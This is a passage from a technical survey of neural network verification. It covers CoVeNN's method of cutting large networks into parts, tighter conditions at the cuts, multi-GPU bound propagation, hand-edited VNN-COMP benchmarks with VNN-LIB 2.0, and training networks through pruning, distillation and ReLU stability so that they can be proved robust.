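3. *Interpolation.* CoVeNN picks a candidate between the two boxes. If s is the sampled limit, c the coarse one and F a factor between 0 and 1, the candidate is s + F(c − s). With F = 0.5, this gives 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 for n₁ and 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 for n₂.
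4. *Refinement.* The verifier tries to prove the candidate limits. It succeeds for n₂, but for n₁ it can prove only that the value exceeds 3.5 by at most 0.5. This still proves a limit of 4, so CoVeNN uses ±4 and ±7.
5. *Final check.* With this smaller box, the verifier proves y₁ > y₂ for N₂.

The paper lists ±3 and ±5 as the candidates, but these values do not follow from its formula. The final box of ±4 and ±7 is the same either way.

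Tightening every limit in a large network would take too long, so CoVeNN tightens only the widest ones in each round. In the experiments, it stopped after four rounds or one hour.

Sampling and interpolation affect only which limits CoVeNN tries. Since the verifier proves every limit before CoVeNN adds it to the chain, a bad guess wastes time but cannot make the result wrong. The final proof is therefore sound if the verifier is sound. The method is not complete, because the search may end without finding a suitable box.

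### How much CoVeNN proved

Duong and colleagues tested seven networks trained on small colour images, with 20 properties each. Four were residual classifiers, which were tested for local robustness. The other three were variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct it. Their properties required the reconstruction of a slightly altered image to stay close to the original image. The table shows how many properties each tool proved.

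| Network | Layers | Neurons | CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | NeuralSAT alone | α,β-CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, basic | 20 | 43,000 | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual, 6 blocks | 20 | 283,000 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Residual, 12 blocks | 38 | 627,000 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual, 18 blocks | 56 | 700,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
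| Residual, 36 blocks | 110 | 1,032,000 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of 140 | | | 95 | 14 | 11 |

The published abstract by Duong et al. summarises this as "nearly 7 times more problems". That ratio depends on the choice of networks. The researchers considered many competition problems too easy for the best verifiers and looked for networks that those verifiers could not handle. On the six-block network, which fits in memory, CoVeNN made no cut and proved the same number of properties as NeuralSAT. The experiment shows that cutting helps when a network is too large for memory, but provides no evidence that it helps otherwise.

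CoVeNN proved 45 properties with only the coarse boxes. Refinement added 41 proofs on the autoencoders and nine on the 18-block network, but none on the 110-layer network. The coarse boxes were enough for all 13 proofs on that network, and the improvement came from cutting it into three parts.

The number of neurons tightened per round also affected the result. CoVeNN proved 83 properties with 64 neurons, 95 with 128, and 91 or 92 with 256. Duong and colleagues compared these settings on the same problems they used for their reported results, which slightly favours CoVeNN, but even the worst setting proved far more than 14.

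With α,β-CROWN as the underlying verifier, CoVeNN proved 59 properties. Nearly all of the gap between the two versions of CoVeNN is on the autoencoders; on the residual networks, they proved 49 and 51 properties. Several of α,β-CROWN's optimisations do not support transposed convolutions, the layers that enlarge an image, and Duong and colleagues did not tune the verifier as its developers would.

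CoVeNN returns only "unsat" or "unknown". As with a slice, a violation in N₂ may start from values that never occur, so CoVeNN cannot report it as a counterexample. A user who suspects that a property is false still has to run an attack on the whole network. The experiments show little about how much this matters, because 98 of the 140 properties are known to be true and no tool settled the other 42.

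### What is lost at a cut

Some of those 42 properties may be true but impossible to prove with boxes. The earlier example shows how this can happen. There, y is the sum of h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the property is y ≤ 2.5. Without a cut, linear bounds gave y ≤ 3, and splitting into cases gave the true maximum of 2.

If we cut the network at h₁ and h₂, the tightest box lets each range from 0 to 2, so the bound on y is again 4, as it was with interval propagation.

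Refining the box cannot help here. The input (1, 1) gives h₁ = 2 and the input (1, −1) gives h₂ = 2, so any smaller box would leave out values that occur. Sampling finds the same limits, so there is no gap to interpolate across. Better verifiers for N₁ and N₂ would not help either, because the proof depends on h₁ and h₂ never both being 2 for the same input, and a box cannot express that.

We can avoid this problem by using several boxes. If we divide the range of x₂ into four strips of width 0.5, then in the strip from a to a + 0.5, h₁ is at most a + 1.5 and h₂ is at most 1 − a. Their sum is at most 2.5 in every strip, which proves the property. But we have to repeat the whole chain for each strip, and the method scales badly to images with thousands of inputs.

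### Assumptions that keep values linked

A single, more detailed condition could also preserve the link. The simplest is an extra inequality such as h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, which a verifier can prove about N₁. It is hard to know which sums to limit, since even 1,000 neurons form almost half a million pairs.

A zonotope keeps links more systematically, by writing every value in terms of shared variables. In the example, each ReLU lies between the lines z/2 and z/2 + 1, where z is its input. We can therefore write

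h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + ½ + e₁/2, h₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ½ + e₂/2,

where e₁ and e₂ are unknown errors between −1 and 1. Adding these gives y = x₁ + 1 + (e₁ + e₂)/2, which is at most 3. The x₂ terms cancel because both formulas refer to the same x₂, and the result equals the bound from the uncut network.

Another option is to cut just before the ReLUs, at z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. The tightest box is then a square from −2 to 2 in both directions, which again allows y = 4. The values that really occur form a diamond inside it,

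|z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2.

A ReLU's output is never larger than the size of its input, so y ≤ |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, the exact maximum.

The diamond is the affine image of the input square, the set of points that the layer's weights produce from it. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such images inside an uncut verifier. An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, combined the box with an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. In the example, a circle of radius 2 encloses the diamond and gives a bound of 2√2, or about 2.83.

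| Condition at the cut | Largest y it allows |
|---|---|
| Box around h₁ and h₂, or around z₁ and z₂ | 4 |
| Zonotope for h₁ and h₂ | 3 |
| Circle around z₁ and z₂ | 2.83 |
| Affine image (the diamond) | 2 |
| Box around h₁ and h₂, plus h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 | 2 |

Chiu and colleagues study perturbations limited by their Euclidean length, for which boxes are especially loose. The corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, so with 10,000 neurons they are 100 times as far away. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that are correctly classified and proved robust. On five image classifiers, affine images raised it by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods.

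Those experiments did not involve separate proofs for separate parts, so it is unknown how well the idea would work in CoVeNN. The main concern is memory. A zonotope normally adds a variable for every unstable neuron, and storing a coefficient for each pair of neuron and variable brings back the kind of table that the cut was meant to remove. An affine image seems to need less memory, since it requires only the weights of the last layer before the cut and a simple set for that layer's inputs, but any error in that set remains.

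### Spreading one proof over several GPUs

The alternative is to keep the network whole and find more memory for it. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, from June 2026, adapts two techniques for training large models. Both divide data among GPUs, but only one always preserves the bounds.

With fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), each GPU stores a share of every weight matrix. Just before processing a layer, the GPUs exchange their shares so that each has the full matrix, which they discard afterwards. Each GPU performs the same arithmetic as a single GPU would, and in the tests the bounds matched a single GPU's to the last bit.

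Tensor parallelism also divides the calculation. Each GPU works with its own share of the weights and coefficient tables, which saves more memory. But the GPUs would have to communicate at every step to compute exact CROWN limits for the hidden neurons, so the program uses interval propagation for these limits in the divided layers. The bounds remain sound but become looser with depth, for the same reason as at a cut. For digit classifiers with layers of 256 neurons, the lower bounds differed from those of a single GPU by less than a millionth with two layers, by up to 5.6 with four and by up to 792 with six, which is enough to make a bound useless for most purposes.

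A rough formula shows how the memory needs compare. Suppose a network has d layers of h neurons each, the verifier holds C coefficient tables at a time, and there are P GPUs. The peak memory on each GPU, in stored numbers, is about

- (d + C)h² on a single GPU;
- (d + C)h²/P with tensor parallelism;
- (d/P + 1 + C)h² with FSDP.

With eight layers and two tables, a single GPU needs 10h². Two GPUs reduce this to 5h² each with tensor parallelism and 7h² each with FSDP. Eight GPUs reduce it to 1.25h² and 4h² each, respectively. FSDP always needs at least (1 + C)h² per GPU, because every GPU holds the full tables and one full weight matrix. The measured savings on wide networks were somewhat larger than this formula predicts, since a single GPU also has other overheads.

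| Problem | Method | One GPU | Each of two GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 262,144 neurons | Tensor parallelism | 26,826 MB | 13,513 MB |
| Four layers of 8,192 neurons | FSDP | 14,759 MB | 9,782 MB |
| Eight layers of 4,096 neurons | FSDP | 16,726 MB | 10,232 MB |
| Digit classifier, branch and bound | FSDP | 1,537 MB | 1,541 MB |
| Large residual network (CIFAR-100) | FSDP | 4,611 MB | 4,642 MB |

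FSDP reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide, fully connected networks. It saved no memory on the digit classifier or the large residual network, because the slopes take up most of the memory there and every GPU keeps a full copy of them. The residual network has about 95 megabytes of weights and more than four gigabytes of slopes. The obvious next step is to divide the slopes among GPUs too, but the June 2026 work does not do this, and its tests used only two GPUs. For deep convolutional networks like those in the CoVeNN experiments, dividing the weights therefore cannot yet replace cutting the network into parts.

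Pipeline parallelism, a third technique from training, gives each GPU a group of consecutive layers. This resembles CoVeNN's division into parts, but an uncut backward pass must go through all the layers, so the GPUs would have to send each other full weight matrices at every step. CoVeNN avoids this traffic by passing only a box across each cut.

Better use of a single GPU can also postpone the need for cuts. A network's architecture largely determines which entries of a coefficient table can be non-zero. Singh and colleagues' program, Scepter, works out these patterns once, before any numerical calculation, and uses them to generate a program for that architecture. The generated program can handle independent groups of neurons separately and free the memory for their tables sooner. In exact arithmetic, it gives the same bounds as the general method.

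Scepter ran DeepPoly to completion on a ResNet50 with 2.94 million neurons and a VGG-16 with 13.6 million, without cutting either network into parts. No competing DeepPoly program completed a network with more than about 968,000 neurons, slightly fewer than CoVeNN's 110-layer network has. Part of the memory limit that Duong and colleagues ran into in 2025 may therefore have come from how verifiers were written. But DeepPoly computes only one set of bounds, which may be too loose to prove the property, and branch and bound needs further memory for its cases. The two approaches could also be combined, since CoVeNN can use any sound verifier that reports its bounds, and one that needs less memory would allow larger parts and fewer cuts.

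## Rebuilding a network to fit the property or the tool

People often edit a network by hand before verifying it. Some add layers because the specification language cannot express their property. Others replace all or part of the network because verifiers cannot handle the original. Developers created several competition benchmarks in these ways, and Ladner and colleagues reproduce the developers' descriptions of the changes.

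### Adding layers around the network

The LinearizeNN benchmark uses the aircraft taxiing controller, already joined to its image generator. Its developers had approximated the controller with a set of linear formulas, each for one part of the input region, and wanted to prove that the network stays close to them. For every x in such a part, the property is

Ax + b + l ≤ N(x) ≤ Ax + b + u,

where Ax + b is the linear formula, and l and u set the permitted error. To get around the limits of VNN-LIB 1.0, the developers added a skip connection that carries x to the output, followed by a linear layer that combines x with N(x). If this layer computes N(x) − Ax, the specification needs only two constant limits, b + l and b + u.

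The same trick works on the small example network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Its output always lies between x₁ and x₁ + 1. To state this in version 1.0, one adds an output w = y − x₁ and has the verifier prove that 0 ≤ w ≤ 1.

The networks in the ml4acopf benchmark take the demand for power across an electricity grid and predict a solution to the AC optimal power flow problem, which is the problem of how to run the generators. The benchmark's developers wanted to prove that the predictions never violate the grid's constraints by more than a tolerance. These constraints require power to balance at every junction, each line to stay within its thermal limit, and generators and voltages to stay within their ranges.

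Checking these constraints requires sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacks. In a simplified line without losses, for example, the power flow is

V₁V₂ sin(θ)/X,

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, θ is the difference between their phase angles and X is a constant of the line. If both voltages are 1, θ is 0.2 and X is 0.1, the flow is about 1.99. With a limit of 1.9, the violation is about 0.09. The developers built calculations of this kind into a second part of the network, which outputs the size of each violation. The first part, which makes the predictions, contains only matrix multiplications and ReLUs.

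NN4Sys is a collection of networks that do jobs inside computer systems such as databases. *NN4SysBench*, by Lin, He and colleagues, describes two ways of building a larger network from copies of one of them. A dual-model is the side-by-side pair used for monotonicity, plus a step that subtracts one result from the other, so that the property becomes a limit on one number. A chain-model covers several time steps by connecting k copies, each of which passes its output to the next, and the property is about the last output. For example, a network that controls how fast a computer sends data should eventually raise the rate if conditions stay good. For this network, chaining raises the number of inputs from 30 to 151 and the longest path through the graph from 6 operations to 40.

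In each case, the larger graph computes the original network's function as one of its steps. A proof about the larger graph therefore applies exactly to the original network, as long as the added layers are correct.

### Replacing the network

NN4Sys also includes the learned database index, a two-stage tree of small models that predicts a record's position from its key. The property also covers keys missing from the database. Suppose 100 and 108 are neighbouring keys, stored at positions 40 and 41, and the permitted error is 5. The index must then predict a position between 35 and 46 for every key from 100 to 108.

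*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) explains that verifiers did not support switching from the first stage to one of the second-stage models. *Characterizing Neural Network Verification for Systems with NN4SYSBENCH* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt from that year to merge all the models into one network with extra "gluing" neurons, but the added neurons made verification numerically unstable.

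A small example suggests why. Suppose one model predicts position 40 for keys below 0.5 and another predicts 60 for all other keys. A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot jump from one to the other. It can only compute a gate g that rises steeply from 0 to 1, say between the keys 0.5 and 0.501, and then output

ReLU(40 − 100g) + ReLU(60 − 100(1 − g)).

This gives 40 when g is 0 and 60 when g is 1. But at the key 0.5005, where g is 0.5, it gives 10, although the original index gives 60. A steeper gate makes the faulty range narrower, but it needs larger weights, which magnify rounding errors.

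He and colleagues instead trained a single new network to do the work of the whole tree, which they say takes far more resources than training the tree. The network has a four-layer version and a six-layer version, both with 128 neurons per layer, and indexes a database of 150,000 keys. It computes a different function from the original index. This is easy to miss because *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes the step as merging the networks, whereas the 2026 description refers to training a new one.

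Lin and colleagues warn that a violation in their retrained networks does not necessarily mean that the original system is unsafe. A proof about the retrained networks does not show that the original is safe, either. According to the NN4SysBench website, the developers trained the index networks in a loop of training and verification, so successful proofs are expected. The final version of the original index used linear models instead of neural networks. If both stages are linear, a short program could check the original directly, since a linear function takes its largest and smallest values at the ends of an interval.

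Some of the other replacements differ more from the originals. The original learned Bloom filter, a compact test of whether an item belongs to a set, uses a recurrent network to process text. Its replacement in NN4SysBench is a fully connected network that takes a latitude and a longitude as input.

The YOLO benchmark is based on YOLOv2, a network that finds objects in images. To make verification simpler, the benchmark's developers replaced YOLOv2's large backbone, which extracts features from the image, with a much smaller network. The new model takes 52 × 52 pixel images and proposes five boxes in each cell of a 13 × 13 grid, or 845 in total. The property to verify is that, after any small change to the image, at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. The model keeps YOLOv2's style of output, so the benchmark tests whether verifiers can handle properties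 that involve many boxes at once, but it provides no evidence about the robustness of the full YOLOv2.

LSNC-ReLU, which tests whether a neural controller keeps a drone stable, instead replaces the equations for the drone's motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate that motion. This leaves ReLU as the only nonlinear operation. A proof would apply to the original equations only if there were also a guaranteed limit on the network's error in imitating the motion.

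A network can sometimes be rebuilt to fit a tool without changing the function it computes. TLLVerifyBench uses networks with several parallel paths, which many verifiers do not accept. The developers stacked the paths into ordinary fully connected layers, which compute the same function but contain many zero weights. The largest of these networks has 67 million parameters, although it takes only two inputs.

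### The case for editing by hand

The main argument for these edits is that they let people start verifying now. Power engineers who need a guarantee about thermal limits cannot wait for a specification language that supports sines, but they can use existing verifiers if they add layers to the network. The method is also flexible, because a property can include anything that a graph of operations can compute.

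Added layers can make a proof easier. In the example with w = y − x₁, CROWN gives the linear bound y ≤ x₁ + 2. If an added layer computes the subtraction, the x₁ terms cancel and w is at most 2. A verifier that bounded y and x₁ separately would get 3 − (−1) = 4. Neither bound proves that w is at most 1, but 2 is a tighter starting point for branch and bound.

Replacements have a different justification, which is that tools can't be compared on a benchmark that none of them can run. Lin and colleagues therefore publish two versions of NN4SysBench. The "vanilla" version keeps the original networks and the properties that an ideal verifier should handle, and the "compatible" version is for today's verifiers. On the compatible version, they found that Marabou was very fast on some small networks, while α,β-CROWN solved some large ones that Marabou could not.

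This is a good argument as long as people treat the results as measurements of verifiers. Lin and colleagues say the compatible networks are about as hard to verify as the originals, but that is hard to test while verifiers cannot run many of the originals. The comparisons also don't always use equivalent networks. The website lists separate Marabou versions of two applications, and the one for a job scheduler has a different type of graph layer. Even then, some of the chain-models contained operations that neither verifier supported.

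Moving a condition from the specification into the network can also rule out some verifiers. The ml4acopf networks need a verifier that supports sines, squares and sigmoids, and the benchmark is missing from the lists of those entered by CORA, nnenum, Bright and ACT in 2026.

### What can go wrong

A network with a property built into it can only be used to check that property. LinearizeNN has ten network files for its 60 problems, although its description mentions only one controller. After retraining that controller, the developers would have to rebuild all ten files. If they forgot one, the verifier would still produce proofs from it, but they would be about the old weights.

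Mistakes in the added layers are a more serious problem. Suppose a verifier does not support skip connections, so a developer carries x₁ through the example's hidden layer with an extra neuron, using ReLU(x₁ + 1) − 1. When x₁ ≥ −1, this equals x₁, and the neuron is always on, so it adds no difficulty for the verifier. But if a colleague reuses the file for inputs down to −2, the expression gives −1 instead of −2 at x₁ = −2, and the verifier checks the wrong property without warning.

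The specification can contain mistakes too. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that users of VNN-LIB have to negate their properties by hand. The negation of 0 ≤ w ≤ 1 is "w is below 0 or above 1". A user who writes these as two separate assertions asks for a w that is both below 0 and above 1. No such number exists, so a verifier correctly returns "unsat" for every network, and the user believes the property holds.

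Running the original network on a counterexample shows whether the counterexample is real, but this check can't detect a false proof. It helps to compare the edited network with the original on many inputs, including some at the edges of the region, and to check that the verifier refutes an encoded property known to be false. Neither test can show that the encoding is right everywhere.

Software can take over much of this work. Property reduction in DNNV derives the extra layers automatically. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) presents an algorithm that translates more readable specifications, including ones with several networks. Cordeiro and colleagues describe two such languages, Vehicle and CAISAR, and note that CAISAR works with far more verifiers. A compiler can also have bugs, but fixing one corrects every later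 translation, while each hand-made encoding needs its own check.

### Which edits VNN-LIB 2.0 makes unnecessary

Some of these edits worked around the limits of VNN-LIB 1.0, and a new version of the language can remove the need for them. It cannot remove the need for edits that make up for the limits of verifiers.

| Benchmark | Edit | Original function kept? | Still needed with VNN-LIB 2.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
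| LinearizeNN | skip connection and linear layer | yes | no |
| NN4Sys, dual-models and chain-models | extra copies of the network | yes, for the network copied | no |
| ml4acopf | layers that compute violations | yes | partly |
| NN4Sys, index | one new network instead of a tree | no | not to state the property |
| TLLVerifyBench | parallel paths stacked into layers | yes | yes, for some tools |
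| YOLO | much smaller backbone | no | yes |
| LSNC-ReLU | learned imitation of the drone's motion | for the controller, but not the physics | yes |

In version 2.0, an assertion can mix inputs and outputs. The failure of x₁ ≤ y ≤ x₁ + 1 takes two lines, with no change to the network:

```
(assert (or (< Y[0] X[0])
            (> Y[0] (+ X[0] 1.0))))
```

Dual-models are unnecessary because a specification can declare the same network twice. The grammar can also express chain-models, because an assertion can set an input of one copy equal to an output of the previous copy.

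The sines in ml4acopf still have to be inside a network, but they no longer have to be in the same file as the predictor. A user could declare the predictor and the constraint checker as two networks and set the checker's inputs equal to the predictor's outputs. The predictor's file would stay unchanged, and the same checker would work for any predictor for that grid. The verifier would still have to analyse the two networks together, because bounding them separately would lose the relationships between values, as happens at a cut.

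The index tree could be stated similarly, with every small model declared as a network. The failure condition would be a list of alternatives, such as "the first stage selects model A and A's position is wrong, or it selects model B and B's position is wrong". This list would be long for a large tree, and it is unclear whether verifiers could handle it.

The 2026 descriptions of LinearizeNN, ml4acopf and NN4Sys still include the old edits, and tools fell back on version 1.0 when a version 2.0 file contained an unfamiliar construct. Roy and colleagues also let developers declare that their tool accepts only specifications with a single network, so they can adopt the new syntax first and add features later. Users of such a tool still need merged files.

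Benchmarks written only for version 2.0 show what is possible without such edits. Two of them, one on adaptive cruise control and one called "smart turn multimodal", each have 50 problems on a single network file. Their names suggest nonlinear conditions and several kinds of input, but their developers have not yet published descriptions.

The full YOLOv2 is too large to verify, and verifiers have difficulty with the equations of a drone's motion. No specification language can solve either problem. The same applies to the size of the competition's vision transformers, which their developers also made smaller.

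## Training and reshaping networks so that they can be proved safe

Someone who replaces a network so that verification succeeds can also deploy the replacement. The proof then applies to the model in use, even if that model computes a different function from the original. Many researchers therefore treat provability as a design goal alongside accuracy.

### Why ordinary training is not enough

The main argument for this approach is that ordinary training often produces networks that lack the properties to be proved. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained an image classifier to imitate a robust network, but only on unaltered images. It correctly classified 81% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. When an attack could change every pixel by up to 8/255 of the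 brightness range, it correctly classified only 0.5%. No verifier can prove that the network is robust on the remaining images, because it is not robust on them.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on the altered images that an attack finds, removes much of the network's vulnerability to such attacks but does not make proofs feasible. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares adversarially trained networks with networks of the same design that were also trained for provability. The verifier had up to ten minutes per image.

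| Dataset and pixel change | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | adversarial | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| | for provability | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| | for provability | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | adversarial | 47.2% | 34.2% | 17.4% |
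| | for provability | 43.8% | 32.3% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | adversarial | 40.3% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| | for provability | 28.2% | 17.9% | 5.6% |

The last column covers only the first 500 test images, so it can slightly exceed the column before it. In the first row, attacks fail on 73% of the images, but the verifier can prove robustness for about 1%. For most of the images where attacks fail but the verifier finds no proof, nobody knows whether the network is robust.

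Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, explain why developers end up with networks like these. Adding neurons rarely harms accuracy but increases verification time, so a developer who looks only at accuracy has little reason to stop. The error a project can tolerate sets a minimum complexity for the network, and the verification time it can tolerate sets a maximum. The researchers call the range between these limits the "complexity sweet spot" and suggest deploying a network from inside it. Three of the four later designed DNNV, which leaves networks unchanged.

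### Pruning before verification

Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, tested two kinds of pruning. Neither preserves the network's function.

Neuron pruning relies on batch normalisation, which multiplies each neuron's normalised sum by a constant γ. During training, the method adds a penalty to the loss,

λ · (sum of |γ| over all hidden neurons),

which pushes many of these constants towards zero. A neuron with a γ near zero has an almost constant output, so the network can do without it. The program sorts the neurons by γ, deletes those with the smallest values and trains the rest again. Weight pruning instead sets the smallest weights to zero and retrains, which usually leaves the number of neurons unchanged.

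The table shows the results for a small digit classifier. Each verifier had ten minutes per problem, and each pixel could change by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. ERAN is a verifier that combines bound propagation with mixed-integer programming.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Accuracy | Marabou (of 19) | MIPVerify (of 20) | ERAN (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 112 | 98.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
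| A quarter of the neurons removed | 83 | 98.2% | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Half of the neurons removed | 55 | 97.5% | 5 | 15 | 17 |
| Three quarters of the neurons removed | 27 | 95.1% | 18 | 16 | 20 |
| 90% of the weights removed | 112 | 98.2% | 8 | 5 | 14 |

Removing three quarters of the neurons made nearly all the problems solvable and lowered accuracy by three percentage points. But a problem also counts as solved when the verifier refutes the property. In the most heavily pruned network, accuracy under a simple attack fell from 32% to 17%, so pruning made the network easier to analyse but less robust.

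With half of its 224 hidden neurons removed, one network was still too hard for the three tools, which together solved only one verification problem. With four fifths removed, each tool solved at least 14, but accuracy fell from 98.5% to 96.3%.

Much of the benefit came from the penalty rather than from deleting neurons. When Guidotti and colleagues trained the smaller network with the strongest penalty and deleted nothing, ERAN still solved all 20 problems. The solver inside MIPVerify also had less than a quarter as many integer variables to handle as on the weight-pruned network. They attribute this to the solver's ability to drop a ReLU when all its incoming or outgoing weights are zero.

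The same reasoning explains why weight pruning helped less. A constraint solver needs variables for every ReLU, and removing single weights only simplifies the arithmetic between ReLUs. Bound propagation consists mostly of that arithmetic, and weight pruning sped it up more than neuron pruning did. With bound propagation alone, ERAN took 0.23 seconds per image on the heavily weight-pruned digit classifier, 0.40 on the neuron-pruned one and 2.12 on the unpruned one.

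Pruning also caused numerical problems. On some pruned or penalised networks, Marabou immediately returned "unsat" and MIPVerify returned values that were not numbers. MIPVerify's developers confirmed that matrices with many zeros caused problems in the underlying solver. Guidotti and colleagues counted these cases as timeouts, but a less careful user might have taken Marabou's results for proofs. Verifiers have improved so much since 2020 that they can probably handle the unpruned networks today.

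### Refactoring into a smaller architecture

R4V, a tool built by Shriver and colleagues, changes the architecture more drastically. It can drop whole layers, reduce the number of neurons in a layer, or remove the skip connection from a residual block. The resulting network is untrained, so R4V uses distillation to train it (the student) to reproduce the outputs of the original network (the teacher).

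Their main example is DAVE-2, which computes a steering angle from a camera image. They wrote ten properties, each requiring the angle to stay within 10 degrees of the correct one when no pixel value changes by more than 2. On the original network, the verifier Neurify took more than five hours per property on average and returned "unknown" every time. They then searched for a variant that Neurify could handle within three hours per property and whose outputs had a mean squared difference of less than 0.01 from the original's.

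| Layers removed | Neurons | Difference from the original | Result for the ten properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82,669 | 0 | 10 unknown |
| Two fully connected | 81,405 | 0.003 | 10 verified |
| Two convolutional | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 verified, 3 unknown, 1 timeout |
| Four convolutional | 56,621 | 0.008 | 10 verified |
| All but one of the computing layers | 11 | 0.062 | 10 verified within seconds |

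Removing two fully connected layers eliminates only 1.5% of the neurons, yet it allowed ten previously undecided cases to be proved. Removing two convolutional layers eliminates almost 6% of the neurons but helped less. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Depth probably matters more, because bounds loosen with every layer. Each variant also has newly trained weights, which may account for some of the difference.

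The last row shows the risk of making provability the goal. A network that always outputs the same angle is perfectly robust but useless for driving, so a proof of robustness has value only if the network is also accurate. The limit of 0.01 was not very strict, since the original network's mean squared error on the test images was 0.008. Only three of the 16 variants met both limits.

Results were weaker on DroNet, a drone controller with about 475,000 neurons. ERAN's DeepPoly method could not process DroNet's residual blocks. After R4V removed most of the network, ERAN settled all 20 properties, but proved only eight and refuted 12. Training a network to imitate a teacher does not ensure that a property holds if the training does not target that property. For the verifier Planet, R4V also had to shrink the input images from 200 × 200 pixels to 10 × 10, and even then Planet settled only three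 properties.

### Training neurons to stay on or off

Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases in branch and bound, so another option is to keep the architecture and train the network to have fewer unstable neurons. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues call this "co-design" of training and verification. Their method adds a term to the loss that pushes the lower and upper limits of each neuron's sum to the same side of zero.

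*Training for Verification*, by Xu, Mozumder and colleagues, has the same goal. One of its techniques changes the constant added to a neuron's sum. In the small example network, the second neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its sum lies between −2 and 2. Adding 2 keeps the neuron on for all inputs, and subtracting 2 keeps it off. Either change alters the function, so the rest of the training has to compensate. A related method, linearity grafting, replaces unstable neurons with linear ones.

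Computing l and u for every neuron takes time, and the limits depend on the chosen radius. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, avoid the limits altogether. They call a neuron consistent for two inputs x and x′ if its sum has the same sign for both, and they minimise

ordinary loss − β · (smallest total consistency over all x′ near x).

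A gradient search looks for the x′ that switches the most neurons, much as an attack looks for an input that produces a wrong answer. The number of switches has no useful gradient, so the program compares the direction of each layer's vector of sums at x and x′. This is only a rough substitute. If a layer's sums change from (1, −0.1) to (1, 0.1), one of the two neurons has switched, but the cosine similarity is still 0.98 out of 1.

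The table compares the method with ReLU stability training and two kinds of adversarial training, TRADES and Madry. It covers a digit classifier with 1.9 million parameters, trained for pixel changes of up to 0.3 and verified on 1,000 images for changes of up to 0.2. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had two minutes per image.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Stable neurons | Properties proved |
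|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 99.1% | 96.1% | 17.2% | 2.3% |
| Madry | 99.3% | 95.5% | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| ReLU stability | 99.3% | 96.0% | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| Consistency | 99.0% | 96.0% | 68.7% | 46.3% |

This is some of the best evidence for making provability a design goal. The four networks are almost equally accurate and resistant to attack, but the verifier proved about 20 times as many properties for the last one as for the next best.

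But at a pixel change of 0.3, the verifier proved nothing for any of the four, although more than half of the consistency-trained network's neurons were still stable. Combining methods helped in some cases. Adding consistency to ReLU stability training raised the share of proofs at 0.2 by 87 percentage points and lowered accuracy by half a point. On a smaller network, adding consistency to Madry training lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and reduced the share of proofs at 0.1.

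*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) objects that such techniques "do not verify the original neural network". Its own method leaves the network unchanged and looks for neurons that become stable within individual cases of the search. The objection does not apply if the new network is the one deployed, and the two approaches are compatible. Xu (2024), in *Understanding and Enhancing Neural Network Verification Performance*, describes work on both training networks to have fewer unstable neurons and improving a verifier so that it stabilises neurons during the search.

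### Certified training

Certified training puts a verifier's bound inside the training loop. For a classifier with scores s and correct class c, the usual training loss is

L(s, c) = log(1 + Σ exp(sᵢ − s_c)),

where the sum runs over all wrong classes i. The loss is close to zero when the correct class wins by a wide margin. For robustness, training should minimise the worst case,

max L(N(x′), c) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

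Finding this maximum is as hard as verification, so training has to approximate it. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst input that an attack finds, which can only be too low. Interval training takes the upper limit uᵢ of each wrong class and the lower limit l_c of the correct one from interval propagation, and minimises

log(1 + Σ exp(uᵢ − l_c)).

This can only be too high, so a small value guarantees that the true worst case is small too.

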